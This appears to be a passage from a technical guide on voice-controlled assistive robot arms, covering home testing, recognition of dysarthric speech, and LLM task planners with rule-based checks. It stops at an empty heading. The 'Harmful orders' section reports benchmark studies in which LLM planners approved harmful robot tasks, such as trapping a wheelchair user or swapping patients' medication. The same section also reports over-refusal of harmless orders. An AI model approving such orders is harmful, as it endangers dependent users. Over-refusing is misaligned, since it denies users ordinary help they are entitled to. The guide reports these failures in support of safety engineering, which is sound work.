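2. **Write down the rules before the first run.** They should cover the number of runs, the failures allowed, what counts as a near miss, and which events end the test at once. A run that the tester stops counts as a failure.
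3. **Check that the policy uses its inputs.** With the motors off, black out the images, move the cup and ask for a different object. If the predicted movements hardly change, go back to the training.
4. **Do 93 normal runs, allowing one failure.** Use a stand-in, and spread the runs over several days, times of day and places where the user really puts the cup.
5. **Do ten runs for each change, one change at a time.** Alternate them with normal runs from the same starting position, which can count towards the 93.
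6. **Combine the changes that are likely to occur together,** such as lamplight, a reclined seat and a visitor at the table. A policy that copes with each of these alone may fail when they coincide.
7. **Finish with a few runs with the user,** at the slowest speed, mainly to learn whether the approach feels acceptable.

The changes in step 5 could be a lamp instead of daylight, a patterned tablecloth, five extra objects, a drinking glass, a camera turned by five degrees, the wheelchair ten centimetres out of place, a person reaching across the table, and three phrasings that the user uses. If a policy still succeeded 95% of the time after a change, it would have only about a 1% chance of failing three or more of ten runs, so three failures are a good reason to investigate. Ten runs can miss smaller losses, since a policy whose success rate has dropped to 80% still has a 38% chance of succeeding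 in nine or ten of them.

This adds up to 173 runs, or nearly six hours for one task at two minutes a run. Three tasks would take more than two working days, not counting time for fixes. Testers can reasonably save the full count for tasks that end at the user's face or lap and use 20 normal runs for fetching things to a table, as long as no one then claims a 95% success rate for fetching.

When a change breaks the policy, altering the home is often quicker than retraining. The team can bolt the camera down, mark the wheelchair's parking place with tape and put the glasses in another cupboard. The user should have the final say on these alterations, since a policy that works only when nobody moves the furniture may not be worth having. If the team does retrain, it has to repeat the normal runs as well as the ones that failed, because the new policy may fail at something the old one could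 do.

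## Taking voice commands from people with impaired speech

A team testing a policy can type the instructions, but at home the user has to give them, often by voice, and a speech recogniser converts their speech to text for the policy. Many people who need an assistive arm have dysarthria, which makes speech slurred, slow or weak. Current recognisers handle mild dysarthria well, but in severe cases they still get about half the words wrong.

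### Why recognisers fail on dysarthric speech

Dysarthria comes from damage to the nervous system that leaves the speech muscles weak, stiff or badly coordinated. People with dysarthria know which words they want to say, unlike people with aphasia, whose ability to use language is damaged. *Silent Speech Interfaces for Speech Restoration* (Gonzalez-Lopez, Gomez-Alanis et al., 2020) reports that dysarthria affects about 25% of people after a stroke and more than 80% of people with ALS.

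Speech patterns in cerebral palsy are relatively stable, while in ALS they deteriorate (Alsayegh and Masood, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, 2025). Even people in the same severity class can differ widely. Across the eight commercial services Alsayegh and Masood tested, the average error rate was 49.3% for one severely affected speaker and 77.5% for another. Speech also changes within a day. In *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces* (Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues, 2023), a woman with cerebral palsy asked for touch control as well as voice control, which she finds difficult when tired.

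Speech recognisers learn which sounds go with which words from huge collections of mostly typical speech. Someone who can't pronounce "st" may say something close to "top" when they mean "stop", and a recogniser that matches the sound correctly will output "top". The software may also treat a long pause between two words as the end of the command.

People can learn to understand a particular dysarthric speaker, though. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, used to need a classmate to repeat his questions to his lecturer, Fernando Lobo. Lobo now understands him almost perfectly. Condado and Lobo (2026) reasoned in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* that software could also learn his speech patterns.

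### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person meant to say. Added words can push the rate above 100%, so many tests cap it at 100% for each recording.

Word error rate ignores meaning. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a speaker who said "how do you spell exercise". One system output "how do you feel exercise", with an error rate of 20%. Another output "how to spell exercise", which has an error rate of 40% but is much easier to understand. When the command is for a robot arm, getting "cup" wrong matters more than getting "please" wrong.

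### Error rates by severity

The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 recognisers and audio-language models on 11,218 of these recordings. The table shows two of the recognisers, neither adapted to impaired speech. Severity is the average of clinicians' ratings of the speech, from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe).

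| Severity | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

Qwen3-ASR's overall error rate of 13.4% is a poor guide for assistive arms because two thirds of the recordings come from people with Parkinson's disease. The error rate for their speech was 7.3%, compared with 17.6% for ALS and 33.3% for cerebral palsy. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) notes that the project's intelligibility ratings are also heavily skewed towards minimal impairment. The recordings cover five conditions but not spinal cord injury or muscular dystrophy, so these figures don't measure how well recognisers handle the quiet, interrupted speech of someone on a ventilator.

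Audio-language models, which take sound directly as input and can also follow written instructions, did no better. The two best, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Small, had error rates of 13.8% and 13.9%.

Further training on impaired speech greatly reduces recognition errors. Moure and colleagues cut Voxtral-Small's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers it had not been trained on, although it still got 18% of words wrong for speakers with cerebral palsy. In the project's 2025 challenge, the winning team's error rate was 8.11%, against 17.82% for an unadapted Whisper model. About three quarters of that test audio came from people with Parkinson's disease. The 2026 challenge had a harder mix of speakers. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report an error rate of 11.69% for their best entry, against 21.53% for the baseline.

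They also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech, then measured the share of wrong characters in sentences that were not in the training data. Further training helped the hardest group most, cutting its share of wrong characters from 51.9% to 30.6%.

### Short commands and the EasyCall corpus

Some of the best published accuracy figures exclude the words that users of a robot arm most need. Alsayegh and Masood tested commercial speech recognition services in September 2025. GPT-4o got 0.9% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but even the best service got 51.8% wrong for severe dysarthria. These figures exclude all utterances shorter than three words, including "yes", "no" and "stop". A single word has no surrounding sentence to help a recogniser identify it.

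*EasyCall corpus* (Turrisi, Braccia and colleagues, 2021) contains 21,386 recordings of Italian phone commands, made on a smartphone by 31 people with dysarthria and 24 without. The team first surveyed patients about which words they would use to make a call. The final list has 37 commands and 30 non-commands, which are words that sound like a command or form part of one. For example, "tre" (three) is a command and "tra" (between) is not. Developers can use the non-commands to test whether a recogniser rejects words that are not commands.

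Turrisi and colleagues ran Microsoft's and IBM's recognisers on part of the collection. The better one got 6.55% of words wrong for healthy speakers and 61.9% for those with dysarthria. Eight of the twelve dysarthric speakers in this test had only mild impairment, yet their error rates ranged from 25% to 77%. The recognisers are now years out of date, but the gap is a good reason to test single words separately.

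### Four ways to take a command

The error rates below come from different speakers and tests, so they show what each method can do but not which is best.

| Method | Recordings needed from the user | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of commands, with a recogniser trained on the user | Several of each command | About 5% of single words wrong |
| Open-vocabulary recogniser tuned to the user | 765, or 3 hours 22 minutes | 12.4% of words wrong |
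| General recogniser, then a language model that repairs the text | None | 10.9% of words wrong |
| Audio sent to a language model with examples of the user's speech | 5 to 19 | 11.3% of words wrong with 5 examples, 9.5% with 19 |

A fixed list of commands suits the way speech recognisers learn. Nguyen and colleagues found that their model got 0.75% of characters wrong when a person repeated a sentence they had recorded for training, and 5.02% wrong when a speaker from the training data said something new. Part of the gap arises because the familiar sentences were often short commands.

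The second method is Condado and Lobo's recogniser. Condado recorded sentences he had written himself, and they used the recordings to adjust a small set of weights added to Whisper. Lobo then wrote 100 test sentences without seeing the training sentences. On these, the error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. The work ran on one desktop computer, so the recordings stayed under their control. Someone who can record for 20 minutes a day would need about ten days to record the training sentences. A synthesised voice repeats each sentence an average of 1.85 seconds after it ends, which is fast enough for ordering tea but too slow for a "stop" command.

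The repair method has the least direct evidence. One team in the 2025 challenge used a language model to correct its recogniser's text and came fourth, but it had also trained the recogniser on impaired speech, so the result doesn't show how much the repair contributed. A language model can also turn a wrong transcript into a plausible but wrong command. If the user says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "top", the model might change this to "top up", and the arm would pour more. A team using this method should restrict repairs to commands the arm can carry out and keep the original transcript for comparison.

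Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the fourth method in *The Universal Personalizer*. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to use a few recordings of a speaker, with transcripts, as examples. The model's error rate rose from 16.3% without examples to 18.8% with five examples from a different speaker, so the recordings have to be the user's own. For speakers with severe dysarthria, the model still got 26.7% of words wrong with 19 examples.

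When Moure and colleagues gave ten audio-language models a written description of the speaker's diagnosis and clinical ratings, error rates barely changed or rose. Such models can also output text that nobody spoke. Voxtral-Small made more errors than there were spoken words in 2.6% of recordings, and in 8.3% when it was given the full clinical profile.

### How a closed list recovers damaged commands

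Suppose a recogniser gets each word wrong with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A five-word command then comes through intact with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other cases follow from the binomial formula:

| Wrong words out of five | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
| 3 or more | 5.8% |

Suppose the arm accepts only five-word commands from a list, and no two of them have the same word in the same position, such as "Bring me the blue cup", "scratch gently behind my ear" and "now open that kitchen door". The software picks the command that matches the recogniser's output in the most positions. If the recogniser gets two words wrong, three still match the intended command, and no other command can match more than two. The software therefore picks the right command at least 94% of the time.

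The remaining 6% could produce a wrong command if the misrecognised words match another entry. A more cautious rule accepts a command only if at most one word differs, and otherwise asks the user to repeat it. About 74% of commands then go through the first time. A wrong command can go through only if at least four words are misrecognised, which happens in under 0.7% of cases.

Real errors bunch together, because a person who runs out of breath may lose the whole end of a sentence. A dropped word also shifts the words after it, so the software has to align the words with each command on its list before counting matches. The wording of the commands matters more. "Bring me the red cup" and "bring me the blue cup" differ in one word, and if that word is wrong, no comparison with the list can recover it. Renaming the objects "coffee mug" and "water bottle" helps because the commands then differ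 in two words.

Longer commands give the recogniser more to compare but take more breath to say. *Improving Dysarthric Speech Intelligibility Using Cycle-consistent Adversarial Training* (Yang and Chung, 2020) reports that Korean speakers with cerebral palsy, when choosing code words for letters and numbers, preferred short words and the names of foods and animals. The user should choose the commands, and the team should then check which pairs the recogniser confuses.

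### Errors with different consequences

A single error rate hides the difference between a user who has to repeat a request and one who can't stop the arm.

| Error | What happens | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed command | The arm stays still, and the user gets tired repeating it | Easier words, more recordings |
| Wrong command | The arm fetches the wrong thing or approaches the wrong part of the body | Commands that sound different, and a "yes" before contact |
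| Caregiver or television taken for the user | The arm moves when the user hasn't asked | Wake phrase, a microphone near the mouth, a check of the voice |
| Missed "stop" | The arm carries on | A sensitive detector and a second stop signal |

A wake phrase is a word or phrase that makes the software accept a command. It should be rare in conversation and on television, and the user must be able to say it every time. Users who can press a button can use one instead.

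Software can check who is speaking by comparing each command with stored recordings of the user. For people with dysarthria, the check may reject the user when they are tired, and in ALS the user's voice becomes less like the recordings every month. The team therefore has to renew the recordings and measure how often the check rejects the user. A microphone on a headset or near the headrest is a simpler first step, because it picks up the user's voice more loudly than anyone else's. The user should decide whether a caregiver may also give commands.

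None of these checks should apply to "stop", which has to work for anyone in the room.

### Missed stops and false stops

A stop detector scores each sound and halts the arm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real stop commands but also more words that only sound like "stop". The example below uses invented numbers to show the pattern. Scores average 0 for ordinary words, 6 for a clearly spoken "stop" and 4.5 for a slurred "stop", each with a standard deviation of 1, and the television produces 9,000 words an hour.

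| Threshold | False stops per hour | Missed, clear speech | Missed, slurred speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 205 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 31% |

A developer with clear speech might reasonably choose the threshold of 4, but the detector would then miss almost a third of this user's stop commands. VoiceGuard's stop test used only lab members' voices, so it can't rule out this problem.

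The threshold can be high while the arm is parked and low while it is near the body, where a false stop delays the user by a few seconds but a missed one may cause an injury. At a threshold of 3, the television would still interrupt about one in three two-minute drinks, so the system should mute the television during the approach. The team should also train the detector on the user's own "stop", including the version that sounds like "top", or let the user pick a word they can say more reliably.

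### Studies with people who command equipment

There is little evidence on how well people with dysarthria can control equipment by voice, and the most detailed account concerns a smart home rather than a robot arm. Vigouroux and colleagues invited seven people with various disabilities to control lights, shutters, a television and motorised furniture through Amazon's Alexa. Two had speech disorders, and both of them had cerebral palsy. One, a woman who had asked for touch control, gave 47 commands, and the system got 53.2% of them wrong. The other, a 19-year-old man, gave up after four failed attempts. These two participants accounted for 29 of the study's 35 errors.

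Many of the failures came from timing or volume and had little to do with recognising words. Participants spoke before the system signalled that it was ready, waited too long after the signal, or said the wake word too quietly. A loud television also drowned out some commands. Each person had chosen the easiest of three wake words, "Alexa", "Amazon" or "Echo", but an experimenter still had to open the channel for the woman every time. Vigouroux and colleagues suggest a button that plays a recording of the wake word.

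The young man, who also wanted a robotic arm, said he would prefer voice if it worked, "because with fatigue it would be more efficient". Tiredness can therefore make voice control more appealing while also making speech harder to recognise.

Turrisi and colleagues describe an earlier British collection, the homeService corpus, which recorded only five people with dysarthria commanding appliances in their own homes. Condado has used his recogniser in daily life, for instance to order coffee. But when a recogniser gets a word wrong, a human listener can guess the intended word from context, while a robot arm may act on the mistake.

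Work on robots offers less on impaired speech. In *Human Robot Interface for Assistive Grasping* (2018), able-bodied testers found speech the easiest of four ways to control a grasping robot. *VoicePilot* (2024), which describes a feeding robot with spoken pause and stop functions, reports that people at first didn't know what they were allowed to say and were wary of trying. A visible list of commands would help, especially for a person who tires quickly and can make fewer attempts.

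### When speech fails for the day

Before the arm starts work, the user can say five commands to check whether their speech is being recognised well enough that day. If the recogniser normally gets nine in ten commands right, it would miss three or more of the five on fewer than 1% of ordinary days, so missing that many is a good reason to change the method.

The first fallback can be a smaller vocabulary. The screen highlights one option after another, and the user chooses one by making any sound they can produce reliably, such as a hum. This needs no word recognition, but coughs and other voices can trigger it, so the arm should require a second sound before it moves. A caregiver who understands the user can also repeat the command, if the user has allowed the system to accept the caregiver's voice.

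Muscle sensors can help someone whose voice is weak but whose lips and tongue still move. Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues describe a study of single words in which recognisers trained on each speaker got 85% of words right from muscle signals alone, 95% from sound alone and 96% from both. The small gain from adding muscle signals to sound suggests that the sensors are mainly worth wearing when the sound is poor. Other people will turn to a head switch or gaze, which allow fewer choices per minute.

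The user must be able to switch control methods without speaking. The Stretch robot that Yang and colleagues tested uses spoken keywords to turn gesture control on and off. On days when the robot could not recognize their speech, a user with dysarthria would need gesture control but be unable to turn it on.

As a disease advances, the team also has to replace old recordings. With Agarwal and colleagues' method, this could mean recording five new sentences every week or so, whereas a recogniser tuned on hours of speech needs a new training run. Users with ALS should learn the next input method while they can still speak, so that they can explain any problems with it.

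## Turning a personal-care request into checked arm actions

A correct transcript of "bring the cup up so I can drink" doesn't specify which cup the arm should take or what it should do with it. A task planner settles both by turning the request into a sequence of robot skills. In most recent systems the planner is a large language model, which accepts many more phrasings than older software did. But it can also output a plan that the arm can't or shouldn't carry out.

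### Skills, code or a sentence

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, in which the language model chooses from a list of trained skills such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". The model estimates how likely each skill is to help with the request, and a separate learned function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

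p(helps | request) × p(succeeds | situation)

Suppose a user says "I'm thirsty", and picking up the cup scores 0.6 for helping and 0.8 for success, while opening the fridge scores 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each pair gives 0.48 for the cup and 0.03 for the fridge, so the system chooses the cup, then scores the list of actions again for the next step. Neither score reflects the temperature of the drink, so a cup of scalding tea would score just as well.

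*Code as Policies* (2023) has the language model write a short program that calls functions for seeing and moving. The program can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic that nobody specified in advance. A planner can also write a sentence and pass it to a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

| Output of the language model | What software can check before the arm moves | Likely result of a request beyond the arm's abilities |
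|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list of skills | Every step | The request fails, or the model picks the nearest skill |
| Code that calls functions | The functions and numbers, and less easily the loops and conditions | The model combines functions or makes one up |
| A free sentence for a VLA | Only the wording | The arm tries something |

### What the language model adds

Language models outperform older software most when people hint at what they want. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) compares a language model with a keyword-based program on nine spoken instructions, repeated ten times each. The robot using the language model completed 84 of the 90 trials, and the one using keywords completed 44. Both did well on explicit commands, but the keyword program failed every time on indirect requests such as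 "I'm thirsty". Understanding such hints saves effort for someone who can say only a few words at a time. When the speaker revised a request over several turns, the language model succeeded in 90% of trials and the keyword program in 46.7%. The language model's few errors came from matching ambiguous phrasing to a plausible but wrong action.

*VoicePilot* studied people using such a planner to eat. The team connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to Obi, a commercial feeding robot with four bowls and a spoon. The model wrote Python code that could call three functions, which scooped from a given bowl, moved the spoon to the mouth, and scraped down the sides of a bowl. Each function ran a fixed path, so the model could not control the joints. In the first version, the model still imported nonexistent modules and defined unnecessary functions, and the team had to forbid both in the prompt. Later versions let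 the model change speed, acceleration and scoop size. Its speed changes were unpredictable when it chose from a continuous range of 0 to 80 degrees per second. A scale from 0 to 5 worked better, and separate software checked the values before the robot moved.

Eleven older adults aged 72 to 91 then tried the robot at an independent living facility. None had a disability, so none depended on the robot to eat. Their median rating for feeling in control was 7 out of 7, and most completed the five set tasks within three attempts. But only six managed "eat a scoop quickly" on the first attempt. Six also had trouble with scoop size, mainly because the robot had no camera to measure the food left in the bowl. Participants also commonly had difficulty when they asked for things outside the list, such as mixing two foods or getting exactly two blueberries on the spoon.

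Planners for physical care are still rare. *AI That Moves With You* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 papers, published up to May 2025, on large models for people with mobility impairments. Only about 4% of the designs connected a language model to robot actions. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that the physical systems use language models mostly to interpret high-level commands, and that few studies systematically report how such systems fail.

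### Two planners for meals

One of the most developed systems is FEAST, which feeds users with a Kinova arm. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) designed it with two people who need help eating and interviewed 19 others. A language model adjusts the robot's behaviour, while a conventional planner puts the steps in order.

Each skill is a behaviour tree, a fixed structure of checks and actions with a few adjustable settings, such as low, medium or high speed. If the user says the robot is too slow, GPT-4o proposes a change to the settings, and ordinary software checks that the setting exists and the value is allowed. The only steps the model may add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions that the team has tested. The screen then shows the user a short summary of what changed.

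The conventional planner uses preconditions, which are facts that must hold before a skill can start, and effects, which are facts that hold afterwards. Before the arm can pick up the mug, the gripper must be free and the mug within reach. If the robot is holding the fork when the user asks for a drink, the planner adds a step to put the fork away first. One weakness is that the software records each step's listed effects without checking them. After a failed grasp, it would still record that the gripper holds the mug, unless something else detects the miss.

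The two designers with disabilities each completed three meals at home using FEAST, with few interventions by researchers. They are also co-authors of the paper, so other users may need more help.

The second planner judges the plate from a photograph, without such a list of facts. In *Food Acquisition Planning with Vision-Language Models for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Auger (2026) gave GPT-5.1 an image of a plate, the user's wishes and seven possible actions, such as skewering, scooping and pushing food aside. Over 25 invented plates, tried ten times each, the model chose correctly in 208 of 250 runs. It followed the user's preferences every time, and all 42 errors were about the physical world. Nineteen were spatial, such as planning to scoop rice without first pushing aside the salmon on top of it. Fourteen involved an unsuitable action, including all ten runs of one plate, in which the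 model chose to scoop soup with a fork. The other nine were misjudged amounts.

The errors were also concentrated in a few plates. The model got 17 plates right every time, and four plates accounted for 36 of the 42 mistakes, so asking the model again or taking a majority vote over several answers would have corrected few of them. Newer models may have better vision, but this pattern is a reason to test each kind of food and container separately.

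A real arm using two of the actions succeeded in 73% of 124 bite attempts. Only four of the 34 failures were planning errors, all of them attempts to pick up food that was already gone. Most failures happened because the fork lost or missed the food. Each bite took 20.6 seconds on average, close to the 15 to 20 seconds that Auger derives from normal eating speed.

### "Bring the cup up so I can drink" in VoiceGuard

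Xiao and Cossovich put a checking program between the language model and the arm. After the wake phrase, the system sends the user's audio directly to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which they call the router. This removes the separate transcription step, but in tests by Moure and colleagues, models that take audio directly did no better than ordinary speech recognisers on impaired speech.

The router may only fill in a form with six fields, called a packet. For the drinking request it enters the cup as the target and a position at the mouth as the destination. It also names the trained module that should run, lists the checks the packet must pass and stores a transcript. "Bring that" should produce a question instead, and a remark to a caregiver should produce no packet at all. A rule-based program then applies five checks in order:

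1. **Format.** The function and its fields match the fixed schema.
2. **Target and destination.** Both are present and unambiguous.
3. **Skill.** A trained module for this task exists, and the task is authorised.
4. **Readiness.** The arm's controller is ready, the cup is visible, and no stop or pause is active.
5. **Motion limits.** Step size, speed and reach stay within the configured values.

If the target is missing or unclear, the system asks the user. After any other failure, the arm doesn't move. The software logs every packet and its outcome, so people can later check why the arm didn't move or how the system interpreted the request.

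A packet that passes the checks becomes a fixed instruction for SmolVLA, the small VLA that moves the arm. The policy receives the sentence it was trained on, however the user phrased the request. This avoids the drop in success that Fei and colleagues measured when they reworded instructions. The spoken "stop" bypasses all of these steps.

The first author tested the routing by speaking 60 utterances, made up of ten phrasings for each of four supported requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system responded correctly to 55 (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 97%). The speaker knew exactly what the robot could do, which may have raised the score. Xiao and Cossovich don't say what the five errors were. An unnecessary question would be a nuisance, but a packet made from a remark to a caregiver could start the arm.

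In the lab members' delivery test described earlier, the arm succeeded 16 times out of 20. If both rates held for the same requests and the two kinds of error were independent, about 73% of requests would end with the object in the right place. A user would have to repeat the request or get help roughly one time in four.

The checks also can't detect a well-formed packet that isn't the one the user wanted. Suppose the user asks for their glasses and the router enters "glass" and "mouth". If the arm has a module for bringing a glass to the mouth, and a glass is in view, the packet could pass all five checks. The robot should therefore name the object and the destination aloud before it approaches the body.

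### Missing facts

None of VoiceGuard's checks covers the drink's temperature or the user's posture. Either can make a perfectly executed delivery dangerous, because a person who is lying back may choke. FEAST's way of writing preconditions offers a remedy. A skill for giving a drink could require that

holding(cup) ∧ cool(drink) ∧ upright(user) ∧ ready(user)

Planners of this type usually treat any unrecorded fact as false, so the wording of these conditions matters. An unknown temperature blocks the action if the condition is "the drink is cool" but allows it if the condition is "the drink is not hot".

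*L3M+P* (2025) describes a planner that keeps a written record of the home and updates it from what people say as well as from cameras. In a demonstration, the robot had seen a mug that could hold cereal, but after someone told it the mug wasn't empty, it fetched a bowl instead. Across five kinds of household task, the version with the full record succeeded in 65% to 90% of cases, compared with 0% to 55% for a version that relied on vision alone.

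For a drink, a workable set of sources might look like this:

| Fact | Possible source | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The drink is cool enough | The caregiver who poured it, or a temperature sensor | After every refill |
| The user is upright | A sensor on the seat, and the position of the head | Whenever the seat or head moves |
| The drink is thick enough for someone with swallowing problems | The care plan, entered by a person | When the plan or the drink changes |
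| The user is ready | The user's own signal | Before every sip |

Records of the user's state, such as posture, should expire, because an outdated record can be worse than none. If the user sat up at 9:00 and reclined at 9:30, the planner must not rely on the earlier entry.

### Harmful orders and orders from other people

Some requests are dangerous even when the plan is complete. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked the December 2023 versions of four chatbots to rate 31 harmful robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat (running Llama 2) rated ten acceptable, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one. The only task all four rated acceptable was moving people's mobility aids into a corner, which would prevent a wheelchair user from leaving the room.

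The chatbots were better at rejecting crimes that were named than crimes that were only described. All four refused "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. The team ran each prompt once and asked for ratings, without connecting a robot. Under the team's rule, a single dangerous approval is enough to make a system unsafe, but these tests don't give reliable failure rates.

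*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) used a setup closer to the way a planner works. It gave 72 models a simulated patient room, 11 robot skills, and 270 harmful orders, such as giving one patient another's medication. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights, and newer models generally did better. The best model failed on 6.3% of the orders, or about 17. Models were less likely to refuse orders that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings of a medical device, than openly destructive ones.

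Reminding the models in the prompt to behave responsibly barely helped. Among the 17 least safe models, it lowered the average from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless orders. Qiu and colleagues found that prompt instructions are a common safety measure in care robots, so many existing designs rely on a weak safeguard. Training on medical text brought no significant overall improvement either.

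Refusing too much is also a failure, because a user who depends on the arm shouldn't have to argue for a razor or their own tablets. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless orders, compared with an average of 11.9% across all models.

A language model often can't judge an order from its words alone. "Put the wheelchair's joystick on the shelf" may be a sensible request from its owner at bedtime and an abusive one from somebody else. The software therefore needs a rule, kept outside the model, for who may request each function. VoiceGuard's third check has a place for such a rule, but one person spoke all 60 test utterances, so the test didn't include an order from someone else. The safest protection is to give the arm no skill for moving wheelchair controls, call buttons or breathing equipment, so that it can't carry out such an order even if the model approves it.

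A feeding robot can also offer food to the wrong person. FEAST accepts a head position only inside a zone that it sets at the start of the meal. If the camera detects a caregiver's face behind the user, the robot goes to a safe state.

Describing the user in the prompt also carries a risk. In another test by Azeem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave people described as blind, mute or paralysed low ratings for trustworthiness as collaborators. The prompt needs to include physical limits that affect the task, such as being unable to lift an arm, but seldom the diagnosis.

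### Free-form plans or a fixed list

A fixed list of functions limits what users can ask for, but how much depends on the design. In interviews, Jenamani and colleagues collected 46 types of request for changing how a feeding robot behaves. FEAST accepts only checked settings and three kinds of added step, yet by their own count it can meet 36 of these requests, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems. Carefully chosen settings therefore recover much of the flexibility of free-form code.

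The main benefit of a list is that people can test what is on it. Each of VoiceGuard's four supported requests can go through the home test plan described earlier. Testing every plan quickly becomes impractical when a planner may chain functions freely. Ten functions in sequences of up to five steps give 111,110 possible plans, and running each once for two minutes would take 154 days without a break. Chains therefore need rules about which step may follow which, as in FEAST's preconditions.

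A plan can pass a structural check and still be unsuitable for the user. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes software that turned spoken or typed feedback from ten adults with paralysis into decision trees that set a robot's speed, distance and notifications. The software generates ten versions, and a second language model scores their structure, for example whether every branch ends in a permitted setting. If none is flawless, a person has to review them. The second model is instructed to ignore the clinical reasoning, so it would pass a well-formed tree that speeds the robot up for a frightened user. Occupational therapists judged the content separately and found the results safe, and a home system would need a similar review.

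For anything that touches the body, a short list of skills with explicit preconditions is the better choice today, even if it frustrates users at first. The arm can have more freedom when fetching an object to a table, because a wrong plan there usually only wastes time. If the software logs rejected requests, as VoiceGuard does, the team can see which missing skill the user requests most often and train it next.

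### The pilot comparing dialogue with a joystick

People may accept a limited list more readily if talking to the arm is pleasant. In *A Dialogue-Based Human-Robot Interaction Protocol for Wheelchair and Robotic Arm Integrated Control* (Liu, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026), five young adults without disabilities compared dialogue with manual control of a wheelchair with an arm. They did five tasks by talking to a robot that a hidden operator was steering, as in the group's data collection: cleaning, drinking, feeding, and opening a drawer and a door. They used manual control, with a joystick and a game controller, only to open the door.

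Participants' ratings favoured dialogue, with a median of "agree" or better on a five-point scale for all eight statements, including that the robot's control was easier than manual control and that they would prefer it. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions move together, was 0.87 for the five statements about dialogue alone but 0.26 for the three comparison statements. Values under 0.5 suggest that the questions aren't measuring the same thing. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected to master the manual controls with practice.

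Participants learned about the operator before they tried the joystick and filled in the questionnaire, which further weakens the comparison because they were rating the "autonomy" of a system they knew a person was controlling. The study shows that five people enjoyed giving instructions to something that understood them as well as a human does, though one of them wanted it to respond faster. A fair test of today's planners would have joystick users do the same tasks by joystick and by spoken instruction, with the language model's own mistakes and delays included.

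## Deciding whether to ask or to act when the user communicates slowly

If a request doesn't make clear which cup the user wants, the planner can ask or guess. A fluent speaker can answer a question in a few seconds, but someone who types with their eyes may need a minute, and someone who uses a single switch may need five. If the arm asked whenever it was unsure, answering would take up much of such a user's day, but if it never asked, it would keep bringing the wrong things.

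### How long an answer takes

The table gives the time for a ten-word answer, such as "the blue one with the straw, next to the sink", and for a single word.

| Means of communication | Words per minute | Ten words | One word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | 125 to 185 | 3 to 5 s | Under 1 s |
| Implanted speech interface | 56 | 11 s | 1 s |
| Gaze typing | 8 to 10 | 60 to 75 s | 6 to 8 s |
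| Single-switch scanning | 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 min | 30 to 60 s |

The rates for speech and gaze come from the review *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, and the rate for scanning comes from *Alternative communication systems for people with severe motor disabilities*. In scanning, the software highlights items one at a time, and the user activates a switch when it reaches the right one. *Autonomic responses to correct outcomes and interaction errors during single-switch scanning* notes that many people with severe disabilities have only one yes-or-no signal of this kind. Gaze typing is unlikely to get much faster without word prediction, because simulations cited in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* put its theoretical maximum well below the speed of speech.

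One man with ALS reached 56 words per minute using 256 implanted electrodes that turned his attempted speech into text. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*), and his carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up. Other implanted systems have reached 62 and 78 words per minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The man rated 53.3% of his sentences as fully correct straight away and corrected another 12.9% himself. Longer sentences were less likely to come out right, so a robot should ask him questions he can answer in a few words.

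### The ask-or-act rule

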